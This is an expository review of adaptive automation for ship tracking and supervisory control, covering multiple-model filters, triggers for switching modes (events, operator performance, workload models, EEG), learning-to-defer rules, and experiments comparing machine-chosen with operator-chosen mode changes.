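Operators deciding whether to hand a ship to a tracker have to judge how well the tracker will follow it and how well they would manage themselves. An aid that changes mode without being asked has to make similar judgements from measurements. It must assess whether the ship is holding its course or turning, and which method of predicting its position suits that motion. It must also assess whether the machine or the operator should be doing the task now. An aid can get one of these assessments right and the other wrong, for example by choosing the best method for following a turning ship but taking that ship away from an operator who had time to spare.

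### Matching the method to the object

The tracker in the eight-vessel experiments did not use a ship's speed and heading. Using them would have prevented the swap in the earlier example of two passing ships, but would have caused errors if either ship had turned.

The interacting multiple model filter deals with this by running several motion models side by side and keeping a probability for each. *IMMNet* (2026), which combines the filter with a data-driven method, calls it one of the most representative model-based algorithms for tracking manoeuvring targets. With each new signal, the filter goes through this cycle:

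1. Each model starts from a blend of all the models' latest estimates, which allows for the chance that the ship has just changed from one kind of motion to another.
2. Each model predicts where the next signal should appear and how far off it might reasonably be.
3. Each model compares its prediction with the signal that arrives and moves its estimate part of the way towards it.
4. The filter calculates how likely that signal was under each model and updates the models' probabilities.
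5. The filter averages the models' estimates, giving more weight to the more probable models.

Suppose the filter assigns a probability of 0.9 to a steady-course model and 0.1 to a turn model, and the next signal appears well to one side of the steady course. Using Bayes' rule, the filter multiplies each probability by the likelihood of the signal under that model, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

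| Model | Probability before | Likelihood of the signal | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady course | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.018 ÷ 0.048 = 0.375 |
| Turning | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.030 ÷ 0.048 = 0.625 |

The signal fitted a turn 15 times better than a steady course, which outweighed starting odds of nine to one against a turn. *Reference-Filter-Driven Transition Probabilities for IMM-Based Satellite Maneuver Detection* (Han, Choi and Kong, 2026) also starts its filter at 0.9 and 0.1, and declares a manoeuvre when the probability of one passes 0.5. By that rule, this ship is turning, with a probability of 62.5%. The filter still gives the steady course 37.5% of the weight when estimating the ship's position, so it moves gradually from one method to the other. *A Survey of Manoeuvring Target Tracking Methods* (2015) counts it as an advantage that the filter needs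 no separate manoeuvre detector.

Before the next signal, the filter allows for a change of motion. Suppose a steady ship has a 3% chance of starting to turn between updates, and a turning ship has a 15% chance of straightening out. The probability of a turn becomes 0.03 × 0.375 + 0.85 × 0.625 = 0.54. These transition probabilities affect what the filter declares. If the ship had been steady for so long that only the 3% chance remained, the same signal would have raised the probability of a turn to 0.32, and the filter would not have declared a turn. A designer can raise the 3% to catch turns sooner, but the filter will then mistake noise for turns more often.

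Sometimes no setting of the transition probability works. Han and colleagues simulated four orbiting sensors watching a satellite that might fire its thrusters once, without notice. With a 3% transition probability, the standard filter declared a manoeuvre in 6% of the runs in which the satellite changed its speed by 1 metre per second, and in 11% of the runs in which it did not manoeuvre. None of the transition probabilities they tried, from 0.1% to 30%, raised the detection rate for these small manoeuvres above the false declaration rate.

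Other designers let the filter adjust its own transition probabilities from its recent results. Han and colleagues show that this can fail because the blending in step 1 partly corrects the steady model with the turning model's estimate at the start of each cycle. The steady model's errors then stay small even after a manoeuvre, which hides the evidence of a change. They add a separate reference filter that always assumes a steady course and takes no estimates from the others. When this filter's predictions start to miss, the system raises the main filter's transition probability. The system detected 80% of the small manoeuvres along the satellite's path and 98% of those across it, and falsely declared a manoeuvre in 3% of quiet runs. Detection was slow, typically taking 107 minutes for small manoeuvres along the path and 42 minutes for those across it, though larger manoeuvres of 10 metres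 per second took about 4 minutes.

The filter's probabilities also depend on which models are on its list. *A Survey of Manoeuvring Target Tracking Methods* advises including models that cover the target's expected motion, and warns that too many models can be as bad as too few. The probabilities always add up to 1, so if a ship moves in a way that no model describes, the least bad model still gets a high probability. A turn probability of 0.95 means that the turn model fits much better than the others on the list, but it may still fit badly.

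### When a change of mode is worth making

A good motion model tells the aid how to follow a ship. Whether the aid should take the ship from the operator depends on what each of them is likely to get wrong, and what that would cost. The general rule is to change mode when

*L*(present) > *L*(other) + *C*

where *L* is the expected loss in a mode, meaning the cost of each possible error multiplied by its probability and added up, and *C* is the cost of switching. *C* includes the operator's time, the interruption and the risk of confusion about who is doing what.

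Suppose an operator misses 30% of the updates for a certain ship, the tracker would miss 20%, each miss loses 10 points and a handoff loses 4. Over one update, the expected loss is 3 points if the operator keeps the ship and 2 + 4 = 6 if the tracker takes over, so the aid should leave the ship with the operator. Over ten updates, the expected losses are 30 and 24 points. Switching is better only if the tracker's advantage lasts for more than four updates, so the aid has to both assess the present situation and predict how long it will last.

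An aid cannot measure expected loss directly, so it measures something easier and treats that as a sign that the loss is rising. De Greef and Arciszewski reviewed five such signs, or triggers, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* (2009): critical events, the operator's performance, the operator's physiology, models of the operator's thinking, and hybrids of these. They were designing for the Dutch navy, whose crews must classify and identify every ship and aircraft around them and decide which are threats.

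### Events, performance and models at sea

Critical events are the simplest trigger because the aid only has to measure the outside world. De Greef and Arciszewski give the examples of a hostile missile that comes within a certain distance before the crew engages it, and a contact that reaches a set range before anyone identifies it. The machine then takes over only that job. They intend this as a backup for operators who are distracted, have fixed their attention elsewhere or keep postponing a hard decision.

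Such a rule is easy to explain and test, but distance is a rough substitute for time. At 10 nautical miles, an aircraft approaching at 300 knots is two minutes away, while a boat doing 20 knots is half an hour away. A rule set for one will trigger too late or much too early for the other. It also covers only events that the designer listed and the sensors detected, and it may trigger when the operator is already handling the event.

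Performance triggers are closer to what the designer cares about. In the laboratory, researchers often give participants an extra task and treat slower or poorer responses to it as a sign of overload, but nobody would give operators an artificial task in a warship's operations room. De Greef and Arciszewski instead have the machine continuously classify every contact itself, including those the operator is handling, and compare its classifications with the operator's. When the two differ significantly, the machine signals the operator to look again. A growing number of differences, or slower reactions to the signals, suggests that the operator is falling behind.

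Comparing the operator's classifications with the machine's needs no extra task, but it can penalise an operator for being right. If the operator has recognised a fishing boat that the machine still lists as unknown, the difference counts as a sign of trouble. Important events are also few and reaction times vary widely, so de Greef and Arciszewski found neither the comparison nor reaction time sufficient alone. Both measures detect a problem only after performance has dropped, when the operator already needs help.

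A model of the operator can give earlier warning, because it predicts workload from the situation. The naval model uses three factors: how much of the time the operator is occupied, how often they must switch between tasks or objects, and how complex the thinking is. As a rule of thumb, people should not be busy more than 70 to 80% of the time. The aid cannot observe these factors, so it counts contacts and gives extra weight to unknown, suspect and hostile ones. Researchers have also used a workload model with US Army aviators.

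To test the idea, de Greef and Arciszewski analysed an experiment in which 18 students monitored scenarios with 9, 19 or 34 contacts, of which 1, 7 or 16 respectively behaved in a hostile way. Participants rated their workload every 100 seconds, and the ratings rose clearly from each scenario to the next. The result supports the general approach, but because the total number of contacts and the number of hostile ones rose together, it cannot show how much weight each should get.

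Eight Dutch naval officers and assistants worked through realistic 20-minute scenarios, some involving conventional warfare and others smuggling. The smuggling scenarios had more contacts that were ambiguous by the model's criteria. In them, participants left more contacts waiting, reacted more slowly and had more unanswered signals, but they did not rate their workload any higher. De Greef and Arciszewski think that participants kept the work comfortable by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship and accepting the risk of missing something further out. One admitted that his workload "should have been five for much of the time", the top of the scale, because he had not finished the work.

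An aid that relied on these ratings would have offered no extra help in the harder scenarios. An aid that relied on performance could have wrongly classified the warfare officers as overloaded, because they left more signals unanswered than their assistants did. They probably did so because they had been trained to concentrate on difficult cases and leave the easy ones to an assistant, who was absent here.

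A hybrid can use each measure to check the others. In the naval design, performance indicates when the operator needs help, and the model estimates how much work is coming and what kind of help would suit it. Participants did clearly better when the aid could adapt than when it could not, with no difference in rated workload or trust. Performance triggered most of the adaptations. But combining measures does not remove errors they share. If the radar misses ten boats, the model predicts a light load, and the machine's classifications show no disagreement with the operator's because neither has classified those boats.

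The same Dutch research organisation, TNO, has since published a design that relies less on assessing the operator's state. In *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), the mode depends on how sensitive the action is. An uncrewed boat can make a routine manoeuvre and report it afterwards, while an action that might escalate a conflict waits for approval or for a visible countdown to end. Crews set this up before the mission and can lock critical tasks so that nobody can switch them to automatic during it. If the boat acts when the countdown ends, the crew can veto the action but doesn't have to approve it. The design is still a concept, which four naval experts have evaluated in two rounds. It avoids mistakes about the operator's state, but it treats rested and exhausted operators alike.

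### Reading workload from the brain

Physiological triggers use measurements of the operator's body, such as heart rate or electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. They can work continuously, even when the operator does nothing visible. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, tried an EEG trigger with 12 student air traffic controllers finishing three years of training in Toulouse.

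Each student first did three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic. A program used these samples to find which features of that student's brain activity best separated easy from hard traffic, and set a threshold between them. During the test, the program averaged its workload estimate over the last 30 seconds and switched the aid on whenever the average was above the threshold. The aid changed the radar screen by hiding aircraft that would not enter the controller's sector, showing only critical alarms, highlighting the aircraft calling on the radio and making collision warnings easier to notice.

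The students did two 15-minute scenarios, one with the aid available and one without. Each began with five easy minutes and ended with five hard ones. The aid came on more often in the hard part (p = 0.04). The EEG measure of workload in the hard part was lower when the aid was available (p = 0.04), and the students responded faster overall (p = 0.045). They also rated their workload lower, but not significantly (p = 0.068).

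These results are encouraging for the sensing but provide little evidence that the timing of the aid mattered. Aricò and colleagues did not include a condition in which the aid was always on or came on at random, so the students may simply have benefited from a clearer screen. The same EEG measure also triggered the aid and served as evidence that it worked. With 12 people and several p-values just under 0.05, the effects could easily be smaller than they look.

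The program classified about 75% of the practice samples correctly before the 30-second averaging, which should improve its accuracy. But with 75% accuracy, most of its alarms can still be false if overload is uncommon. Suppose a controller is overloaded for 20% of a shift, and the program is right 75% of the time whether or not they are overloaded. In 100 readings, it would correctly detect 15 of the 20 overloaded moments but also give 20 false alarms in the other 80.

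Designers must also decide whether a given EEG reading should increase or reduce automation. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that used EEG to reduce it. Fourteen professional controllers supervised a highly automated system in 45-minute scenarios. When their vigilance seemed low, the system returned some tasks to them, highlighted aircraft they had not looked at and asked them questions about the traffic. With this switching, the controllers spent 39% of the time in the low-vigilance state, compared with 60% when automation stayed high.

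The calibration may have contributed to this large difference. The program's examples of high vigilance came from the first five minutes of a dull session, when the controllers answered two questions about the traffic. Its examples of low vigilance came from the last five minutes, when they had no questions to answer. The program may have partly learned to recognise people who had just answered questions, and the low-automation mode then included more questions.

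Zhou and Liao (2022), in *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support*, argue for using EEG to predict performance directly instead of estimating workload, since lowering workload can also lower awareness of the situation. They recorded EEG from 70 construction workers as they judged whether photographs of building sites showed a hazard. But people's brains respond differently to different kinds of hazard, so a program trained on one kind has to adapt when the scenes change.

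### Why the on and off thresholds should differ

Aricò and colleagues used one threshold for switching the aid on and off. A reading that fluctuates around a single threshold can change the mode repeatedly. The switching rule can prevent this by using two thresholds. Let *D* be the advantage of automation, meaning the expected loss under manual control minus the expected loss under automatic control. An aid in manual mode should switch on when *D* is greater than the loss from switching on. An aid in automatic mode should switch off only when *D* is below zero by more than the loss from switching off. The two thresholds are equal only if switching causes no loss in either direction.

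The same applies to a workload score that stands in for *D*. Here are seven readings in a row, starting with the aid off:

| Reading | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, at 0.50 | Off | On | Off | On | Off | On | Off |
| On above 0.55, off below 0.45 | Off | Off | Off | On | On | On | Off |

The single threshold produces six changes, compared with two for the pair. The gap between the two thresholds must also be wider than the aid's effect on the workload score. Suppose the aid lowers the score by 0.15. A reading of 0.56 switches the aid on, the score falls to 0.41, and the aid switches off because 0.41 is below 0.45. The score then returns to 0.56 and the cycle starts again, even though the traffic has not changed. Lowering the off threshold to 0.35 would stop this, but the aid would then stay on longer after the operator had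 stopped needing it.

Designers can also slow the switching. Aricò and colleagues chose the 30-second average with controllers and human factors experts, partly to keep the aid from switching too often. Di Flumeri and colleagues reviewed the mode only every five minutes, which rules out rapid alternation. A five-minute interval may be fine for countering boredom, but in the eight-vessel task it would span more than seven updates. With separate thresholds, the aid can respond immediately to a large change and ignore small ones.

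### Learning to defer

Machine-learning researchers have worked on a similar problem under the name "learning to defer". A model learns to classify cases and also to decide which cases to pass to a person. In the basic version, it passes on a case when

*P*(person right) ≥ *P*(model right)

with both probabilities estimated for that particular case. If the model gives its best answer an 80% chance of being right, and people like this operator are right about such contacts 85% of the time, the operator should decide. Most of this work concerns images and text, so it covers who should classify a contact better than who should keep its position up to date.

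Errors rarely cost the same, and a person's time costs something too. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, therefore compare expected losses. Their model predicts from weather and river data whether the Columbia River will be dangerously warm for salmon. It should defer when

*r* × *c*(error) > *c*(review) + (1 − *a*) × *c*(reviewer's error)

where *r* is the model's chance of being wrong, *a* is the reviewer's accuracy and each *c* is a cost. In their example, missing a dangerous day costs 100, a false alarm costs 3 and a review costs 1. With a perfect reviewer, the model should pass on a "safe" prediction if it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, but a "dangerous" prediction only above 33%. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, the 1% rises to about 1.4%, because asking is worth a little less.

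The rule depends on how accurate the estimate of *r* is, not just on whether it ranks cases correctly. Yu and colleagues built an estimator from six kinds of uncertainty signal, and it ranked the model's likely errors slightly better than the model's plain confidence did. Yet deferring by plain confidence gave a lower loss, 0.42 a day against 0.57 with the estimator. With a threshold of 1%, the estimator had to distinguish a risk of, say, 0.5% from one of 2%, and it was trained on only 1,195 days of data.

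The operator's accuracy can change as well. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose rate of correctly clearing healthy cases fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. A model that assumes constant accuracy would keep sending them the same cases. Mou and colleagues built a model that accounts for the time and the person's recent results. They tested it on simulated people whose accuracy followed that of real image labellers over 50 images. The combined accuracy of person and model rose from 90.4% to 93.7% for a labeller who got much worse after the 30th image, and by less than one percentage point for a steadier labeller.

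Nearly all of that gain came from the typical pattern over time that the model had learned in training. Withholding the person's recent results reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points. Recent results mattered more when the simulated person had an unexpected lapse, but the model gets them only from cases it passes to the person. If it stops passing cases to a tired operator, it will have no data to show that they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest passing on a case now and then to check, which is sensible for photographs but harder to justify for an incoming missile.

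Other work addresses the same weakness. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues' *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models fatigue as work accumulates, and reports that its method also works for simulated people whose fatigue patterns were not in the training data. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) allows experts' accuracy and availability to change during use. All these methods need feedback fairly soon on who was right, but a ship's crew may learn that hours later, or never. An operator's usual accuracy also does not show how well they will do just after a handoff, so predicting takeover performance is a separate problem.

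### When conditions differ from the training data

When conditions change, an aid can get worse at deciding when to defer as well as at classifying. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, trained models to detect the eye disease glaucoma in a set of about 101,000 photographs, then added noise or blur to the test images. On noisy images, one learned method consistently deferred cases it would have classified correctly and kept cases it got wrong. Even on unaltered images, it had learned to defer mostly diseased eyes, whether or not it could classify them correctly.

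Methods that simply deferred when the model was uncertain generally did better, though one of the five got worse the more it deferred. None of the models classified photographs from a different make of camera well enough for a meaningful comparison.

A more cautious design checks whether a case resembles the training data. When Yu and colleagues moved their model to ten other river stations, such a check flagged every day for review. This was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only if reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time. An operator tracking eight ships is fallible and short of time. Sending the operator every case as soon as conditions become unfamiliar would create the overload that the aid was supposed to prevent.

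The operator may also be least accurate on the cases that matter most. *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 35 participants, mostly students, classified 30 contacts in each 12-minute scenario as friendly, uncertain or suspect. They based each classification on how many of the contact's seven features looked suspicious, and the features changed twice during the scenario. Participants were right about 81% of the time. In the three test scenarios, they correctly classified 96 to 97% of the friendly contacts but only 60 to 75% of the suspect ones, and their mistakes usually understated the threat.

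A model that assumed these people were 81% accurate on everything would defer to them too readily on suspect contacts. The river rule has the same problem, because it assumes a reviewer is equally likely to err whatever the true answer is. Schulze and colleagues plan to add an aid that learns from people's decisions, with a second model that predicts when the first is unreliable. So far they have tested only people working without the aid. If the aid learns from decisions like these, it could also learn to underrate threats, and agreement between operator and aid would then be poor evidence that either was right.

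The second model will need examples of the first one's mistakes, but some mistakes can't be detected from an aid's own measurements. Suppose two ships converge, run side by side for a few minutes and part, and the tracker swaps their labels while they are close together. Each marker then follows a real ship on a steady course. New signals arrive where the filter predicts, so the probability of a steady course climbs towards 1. The number of contacts has not changed, so a workload model's output stays the same. An aid that estimated its reliability from these measurements would rate it as high and keep both ships in automatic mode until a radio call, or an operator who remembered which ship was which, revealed the swap.

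## Experiments comparing machine-chosen and operator-chosen modes

Mode changes can be badly timed whether the aid or the operator makes them. An aid's estimate of its own reliability can be high while it follows the wrong ship, and an operator can keep using a tracker that has got worse. To find out which chooses better, researchers have to give people the same task and aid and vary only whether the aid or the operator switches modes. The eight-vessel experiments don't allow this comparison because the operator chose the mode in all of them. A few other experiments compare the two directly, but most had people hold a cursor steady or watch gauges rather than track contacts.

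### Better results from the less popular aid

Morris, Rouse and Ward (1988) reported an early comparison in *Studies of dynamic task allocation in an aerial search environment*. William Rouse had proposed in the 1970s that tasks be moved between operator and machine. In the paper's two experiments, participants identified targets by eye while tracking with a cursor that drifted on its own, but never too fast for a person to control. A computer could take over the identification. Participants worked without this aid, with the aid under their own control, or with a computer that used a model of human performance to decide when to take over.

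Participants did better with an aid than without one, and better overall when the computer controlled the aid than when they did. Yet they preferred to control it themselves. Having an aid available also improved their unaided target identification, but only when they controlled the aid.

Having help available may have made people calmer or more willing to try. But people who choose when to get help can also keep the easy targets for themselves. Suppose someone identifies 90% of clear targets and 50% of blurred ones, and half of the targets are blurred. If they handled every target alone, they would identify 70%. If they hand over the blurred ones, their score on the targets they handle alone rises to 90% with no change in skill. The computer's choices would produce the same rise only if its model predicted which targets that person found hard.

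Morris and colleagues also found that the need for the aid depended on earlier states of the task as well as the current one, which may partly explain why the computer chose better. An operator who has just come through a busy period may still need help when the screen looks quiet, and a model can account for that history more easily than someone judging by the screen.

### What choosing costs

Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, tried to measure how much attention it takes an operator to arrange help, a problem Rouse had warned about. Their student participants did three tasks at once in each of three 15-minute sessions. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on cross hairs, kept two fuel tanks at 2,500 gallons by switching pumps on and off, and watched four gauges for failures of an automatic correction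 system. The computer could take over only the joystick task.

In the first experiment, half the participants had their tracking switched by an EEG system. Every two seconds it calculated an index of engagement from the last 20 seconds of brain activity:

engagement = 20 × beta ÷ (alpha + theta)

Beta, alpha and theta are the power of the brain's electrical activity in fast, medium and slow frequency bands, respectively. To keep the index steady, the system gave the joystick task back to the participant when engagement fell and took it over when engagement rose. The other participants were yoked controls, who each received the schedule of mode changes that someone else's brain activity had produced.

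In the second experiment, a space bar replaced the EEG. Pressing it automated the tracking for 10 seconds, the average length of an automatic period in the first experiment. The participant then had to take over again. Each person with a working space bar had a yoked partner who received the same 10-second periods without asking for them. Each experiment had 40 participants, and Bailey and colleagues analysed the results of 36.

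| | EEG switched | Yoked to EEG group | Participant switched | Yoked to participant group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (0–100) | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |
| Fuel error | 159.8 | 146.3 | 182.8 | 127.7 |
| Tracking error | 29.8 | 28.1 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
| Gauge failures detected | 87% | 77% | 89% | 82% |
| Instrument readings recalled | 68% | 61% | 64% | 71% |

People with the space bar managed the fuel significantly worse than their yoked partners and rated their workload 21% higher, although both had the same automation at the same times. No other difference between a group and its yoked controls was significant.

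Bailey and colleagues attribute this to participants having to decide whether they needed help. That meant constantly checking how well they were tracking, even when they ended up deciding against help, and the checking amounted to a fourth task. The pressing itself can hardly explain the result, because most participants had the tracking automated for only about 7% of the time, which comes to about 19 presses in 45 minutes.

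Participants who pressed more often tracked worse and reported more workload, which Bailey and colleagues take as further evidence that pressing made tracking worse and added to workload. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with the yoked partners, because participants were told to press when tracking seemed to be slipping. Those who tracked badly would therefore have pressed more often even if pressing had no effect on them. The analysis also appears to count 18 people's three sessions as 54 separate observations, which would make the link look more certain than it is.

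### What yoking can and cannot show

Yoked partners get the same amount of automation in the same pattern, so the amount cannot explain a difference in their performance. Without yoking, nobody could tell whether the space-bar group did badly because they had to choose or because they chose too little automation.

But yoked partners differ in more than the burden of choosing. Let *b* be that burden, and let *f* be the benefit of getting help at moments that suit you. Only the chooser has either. The yoked partner has a cost of their own, *s*, because the joystick goes dead and comes back without warning. The chooser's advantage is therefore

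*f* + *s* − *b*

On fuel management the advantage was negative, so the burden must have been larger than the other two terms combined, possibly much larger, but yoking cannot separate the three. It also cannot show how the choosers would have performed with more automation, because their partners had the same low amount.

The same reasoning applies to the EEG group, whose members did not have to choose modes. Any advantage over their yoked controls would have come from better timing, and perhaps partly from fewer surprises. Bailey and colleagues found no significant advantage in performance or workload. Among participants whose questionnaire answers suggested complacency about automation, those in the yoked group remembered fewer instrument readings than those in the EEG group. This is some evidence that the EEG-based timing helped complacency-prone participants, though recall did not differ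 significantly between the two groups as a whole.

The only significant difference Bailey and colleagues found between the EEG and space-bar groups was in workload, which was 20% lower in the EEG group. They see this as an advantage of the EEG-based system, but both yoked groups also reported low workload, even though their mode changes did not depend on their own brain activity. Sparing people the choice of mode seems to have mattered more than measuring their engagement. If so, a fixed schedule might have worked as well without EEG equipment.

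Experiments on other triggers also leave unclear whether the timing of a change matters. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises US Air Force experiments in which one person supervised several simulated uncrewed aircraft. Participants analysed images faster and more accurately when the level of automation changed with their performance than when it stayed fixed. However, any change of level might have refreshed their attention, regardless of its timing.

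Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, compared two ways of changing the level of automation with 24 people. The level changed with performance for one group and after set periods of time for the other. The groups did not differ significantly in performance, but the performance-based group had significantly more changes of level. Because both the timing and the number of changes varied between the groups, Ruff and colleagues recommended a yoked experiment to separate them.

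### More automation or better timing

Machines often switch automation on more than people do, so an aid that switches itself on may get better results simply because it does more of the task. *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001) shows how this can affect a comparison.

Seventeen students kept the water in two reservoirs between safe limits, reset any of four gauges that rose too high, and clicked on a bar when it turned red. The computer could take over only the gauges. In one arrangement, participants switched this automation on and off themselves. In the others, the computer took over when performance fell below a set standard, and either the participant or the computer switched the gauges back to manual control. The computer measured performance either on the reservoirs alone or by a joint criterion, which also covered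 gauge errors and slow responses to the bar.

| Who switched the gauge task | Display updates in automation | High gauges reset | Mode errors per 100 automated updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant, in both directions | 19 | 86% | 1.4 |
| Computer on, participant off | 53 | 93% | 6.1 |
| Computer, in both directions | 30 | 87% | 9.4 |

A mode error was an attempt to reset a gauge that the computer was already handling. Multiplying the error rate by the time spent in automation gives roughly one such error every four runs when participants did all the switching, and three per run when the computer was involved in the switching. People who have just pressed a key to change the mode have good reason to remember it. The computer announced its changes with a tone and an on-screen message, but these evidently did not keep participants as aware of the mode as switching it themselves did.

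Reservoir control, the main task, was equally good in every arrangement. Performance on the gauges was best when the computer turned the automation on and the participant turned it off. The computer also did the most work in that arrangement, and Montgomery attributes the gains to this heavier use of automation.

Participants who did their own switching had the highest average total score, 1,714. The lowest, 1,367, came from the arrangement in which the computer took over by the joint criterion and participants switched back. But participants earned 20 points for resetting a gauge and nothing when the computer reset it. Events occurred on about 42% of updates, so participants gave up an average of 0.42 × 20 = 8.4 points for each update in automation. When Montgomery added points for the computer's share of the work, the averages became 1,872 and 1,869, so the operators' lead had come from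 the scoring.

In a second experiment with 18 students, Montgomery tried a compromise in which the computer signalled when to change modes and the participant pressed the key. If the participant ignored the signal and performance stayed poor, the mode display changed colour, eventually to red. Two-way switching had caused more mode errors than one-way switching in the first experiment, where the computer made the changes, but it did not when participants pressed the key. Montgomery thinks that taking part in the change kept people aware of the mode, although this explanation relies on comparing separate experiments.

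Montgomery also varied how soon the computer switched modes. One rule acted as soon as performance crossed the threshold, while the other waited until it had stayed beyond the threshold for two updates. The delayed rule reduced automation from an average of 57 updates to 45 and raised scores by about 200 points. Participants reset slightly fewer gauges under it, 91.5% instead of 93.1%, and the advantage in points was no longer significant once the computer's resets counted. Even so, the results depended on details of the rule, so an experiment that favors or opposes machine switching has tested only the particular rule it used.

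### Longer training and choices that last

Bailey and colleagues gave people 20 minutes of practice and made them renew their choice every 10 seconds. Choosing may be less of a burden for people who know the system. In a study by another group, 36 participants trained for three hours on a highly automated process-control simulation and then completed four hours of testing, partly in loud noise to put them under stress. Some participants controlled the automation themselves, while for others it changed in response to events or to their performance.

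No arrangement was clearly best for performance. People who controlled their own automation managed the system more actively and felt more confident in themselves. Workload, fatigue and anxiety were highest among those whose automation responded to their performance. In Bailey's experiments, by contrast, the people who had to choose the mode reported the most workload. Johnson found that switching triggered by performance can also erode trust when it is opaque or poorly timed.

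If the three groups were the same size, each had only 12 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in performance. The higher self-confidence may also have drawbacks. According to Lee and Moray, operators who trust themselves more are less likely to hand work over to the machine, including work it would do better.

Ruff and Calhoun report that Kidwell and colleagues (2012) used the Air Force simulation to compare both ways of switching modes with the same participants. In some trials, the level of automation for analysing images changed with the operator's performance. In others, operators could change it at any time in an on-screen window. When operators controlled the level, they were slightly better at detecting changes, a separate task, but slightly slower at analysing images.

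Ruff and Calhoun suggest that setting the level kept operators alert to unexpected events but also took time. This would explain why change detection was better when operators chose the level, while image analysis was better when the machine did. An experiment that measured only one of these tasks would have missed either the benefit or the drawback of operator choice.

Personality was strongly linked to the level of automation operators chose. Highly extraverted people chose the highest level, at which the machine acted unless they vetoed its recommendation, while less extraverted people chose a medium level, at which it needed their consent to act. Nothing suggests that extraverts were better at catching the machine's errors in time to veto them, so some of these choices may have reflected temperament more than the demands of the task.

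The automation level chosen for one task can also affect performance on another. In earlier experiments with this simulation, operators assigned jobs to aircraft and then planned the aircraft's routes. They finished both tasks faster when the two had similar levels of automation than when one was high and the other low. Ruff and Calhoun attribute this to operators losing track of which task was set to which level. An operator who adjusts each task separately or an aid that adapts one task at a time can create such a mixture.

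### When the computer only suggests

In some systems, the computer and the operator share the decision to switch modes. In *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, Clamann (2003) had 40 novices do a simulated air traffic control task while monitoring a gauge. How well they monitored the gauge served as a measure of workload and triggered changes in the air traffic task. The computer suggested each change in one trial and imposed it in another.

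People controlled traffic significantly better during automated periods when the computer had suggested the automation. Clamann had expected suggestions to be a nuisance when the automation helped with analysis or decisions, because considering them would use up attention those tasks needed. There was no sign that this difference depended on which stage of the task was automated. But the participants were divided among four kinds of automation and a control group, with about eight in each if the groups were equal, so such a dependence would have been hard to detect.

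The comparison also favours suggestions because people could turn down a badly timed change, and that moment would then not count as automated. Under the imposing system, every change led to an automated period, including badly timed ones. Results from automated periods alone would therefore tend to look better with suggestions, even if people did no better over the whole trial.

### The case for operator control

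Gloria Calhoun of the US Air Force Research Laboratory argued in 2022 for leaving control of the automation to the operator. Experiments from her laboratory show some difficulties with letting the machine choose the level instead. In the laboratory's first comparison of adaptive and fixed automation, the aid raised its level more often than it lowered it. Ruff and Calhoun explain that people perform better with more automation, so once the level was high, their results seldom met the standard for lowering it. The aid used the combined performance of the operator and the machine as its measure of the operator.

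A strict criterion for lowering the level of automation can keep an aid at a high level. Suppose the aid raises the level when accuracy falls below 70% and lowers it only when accuracy stays above 95%. If the operator and machine together reach 92%, the aid never lowers the level, even if the operator could now manage 90% alone. Calhoun's team made the criteria for lowering the level easier to meet, which kept participants at lower levels, but the number and timing of changes still varied a great deal between people and from trial to trial.

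*Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* bases a broader argument on how people delegate to other people. A supervisor can assign all or part of a job and add instructions about how to do it, without approving every step or waiting for the subordinate to decide which jobs to take over. For a machine to accept such orders, it and the operator need a shared model of the task that breaks large jobs into smaller ones.

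On a contact display, an operator might tell the aid to track everything north of the ship but to ask before matching signals whenever two vessels come close together. The operator could give that order in a quiet period, when they have attention to spare. This answers part of Rouse's objection, because operators can arrange help before they need it. But it works only for situations the operator has foreseen.

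Better controls can also make delegation quicker. Ruff and Calhoun describe an interface on which operators can fly an aircraft by hand or call up a "play", a spoken command that starts planning for a series of automated tasks. Nineteen operators of uncrewed aircraft gave it encouraging ratings. Another control lets the operator draw the aircraft's next path with the stick and throttle. Participants could typically draw a complex path in under a minute, which saved about 90% of the operator's attention compared with the estimated time needed to fly it by hand. These evaluations did not include a machine that chose the mode itself.

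### The case against it

A quicker interface reduces the time operators take to carry out a choice, but does little to reduce the time they spend deciding whether to make one. Bailey's participants only had to press the largest key on the keyboard, yet they reported more workload than people who had no choice.

People's preference for being in charge is poor evidence that they choose well. Morris's participants did better with the aid they liked less, and in the signal-detection experiments by Thropp and colleagues, people with a fixed arrangement generally did better than those with a free choice. *Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* describes a system that suggested solutions to air traffic controllers when they had made too many decisions that complicated their own work. The system improved safety and efficiency compared with manual control, but it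 did not lower workload ratings, and more support made participants more frustrated and less willing to accept it.

That experiment compared machine-triggered advice with no advice, so it cannot show whether controllers would have asked for help at better moments. Its designers concluded that, unless machines get better at inferring people's intentions, support should help controllers combine information and leave decisions to them. Preference also matters because, outside experiments, operators may switch off an aid they dislike and lose its performance benefit.

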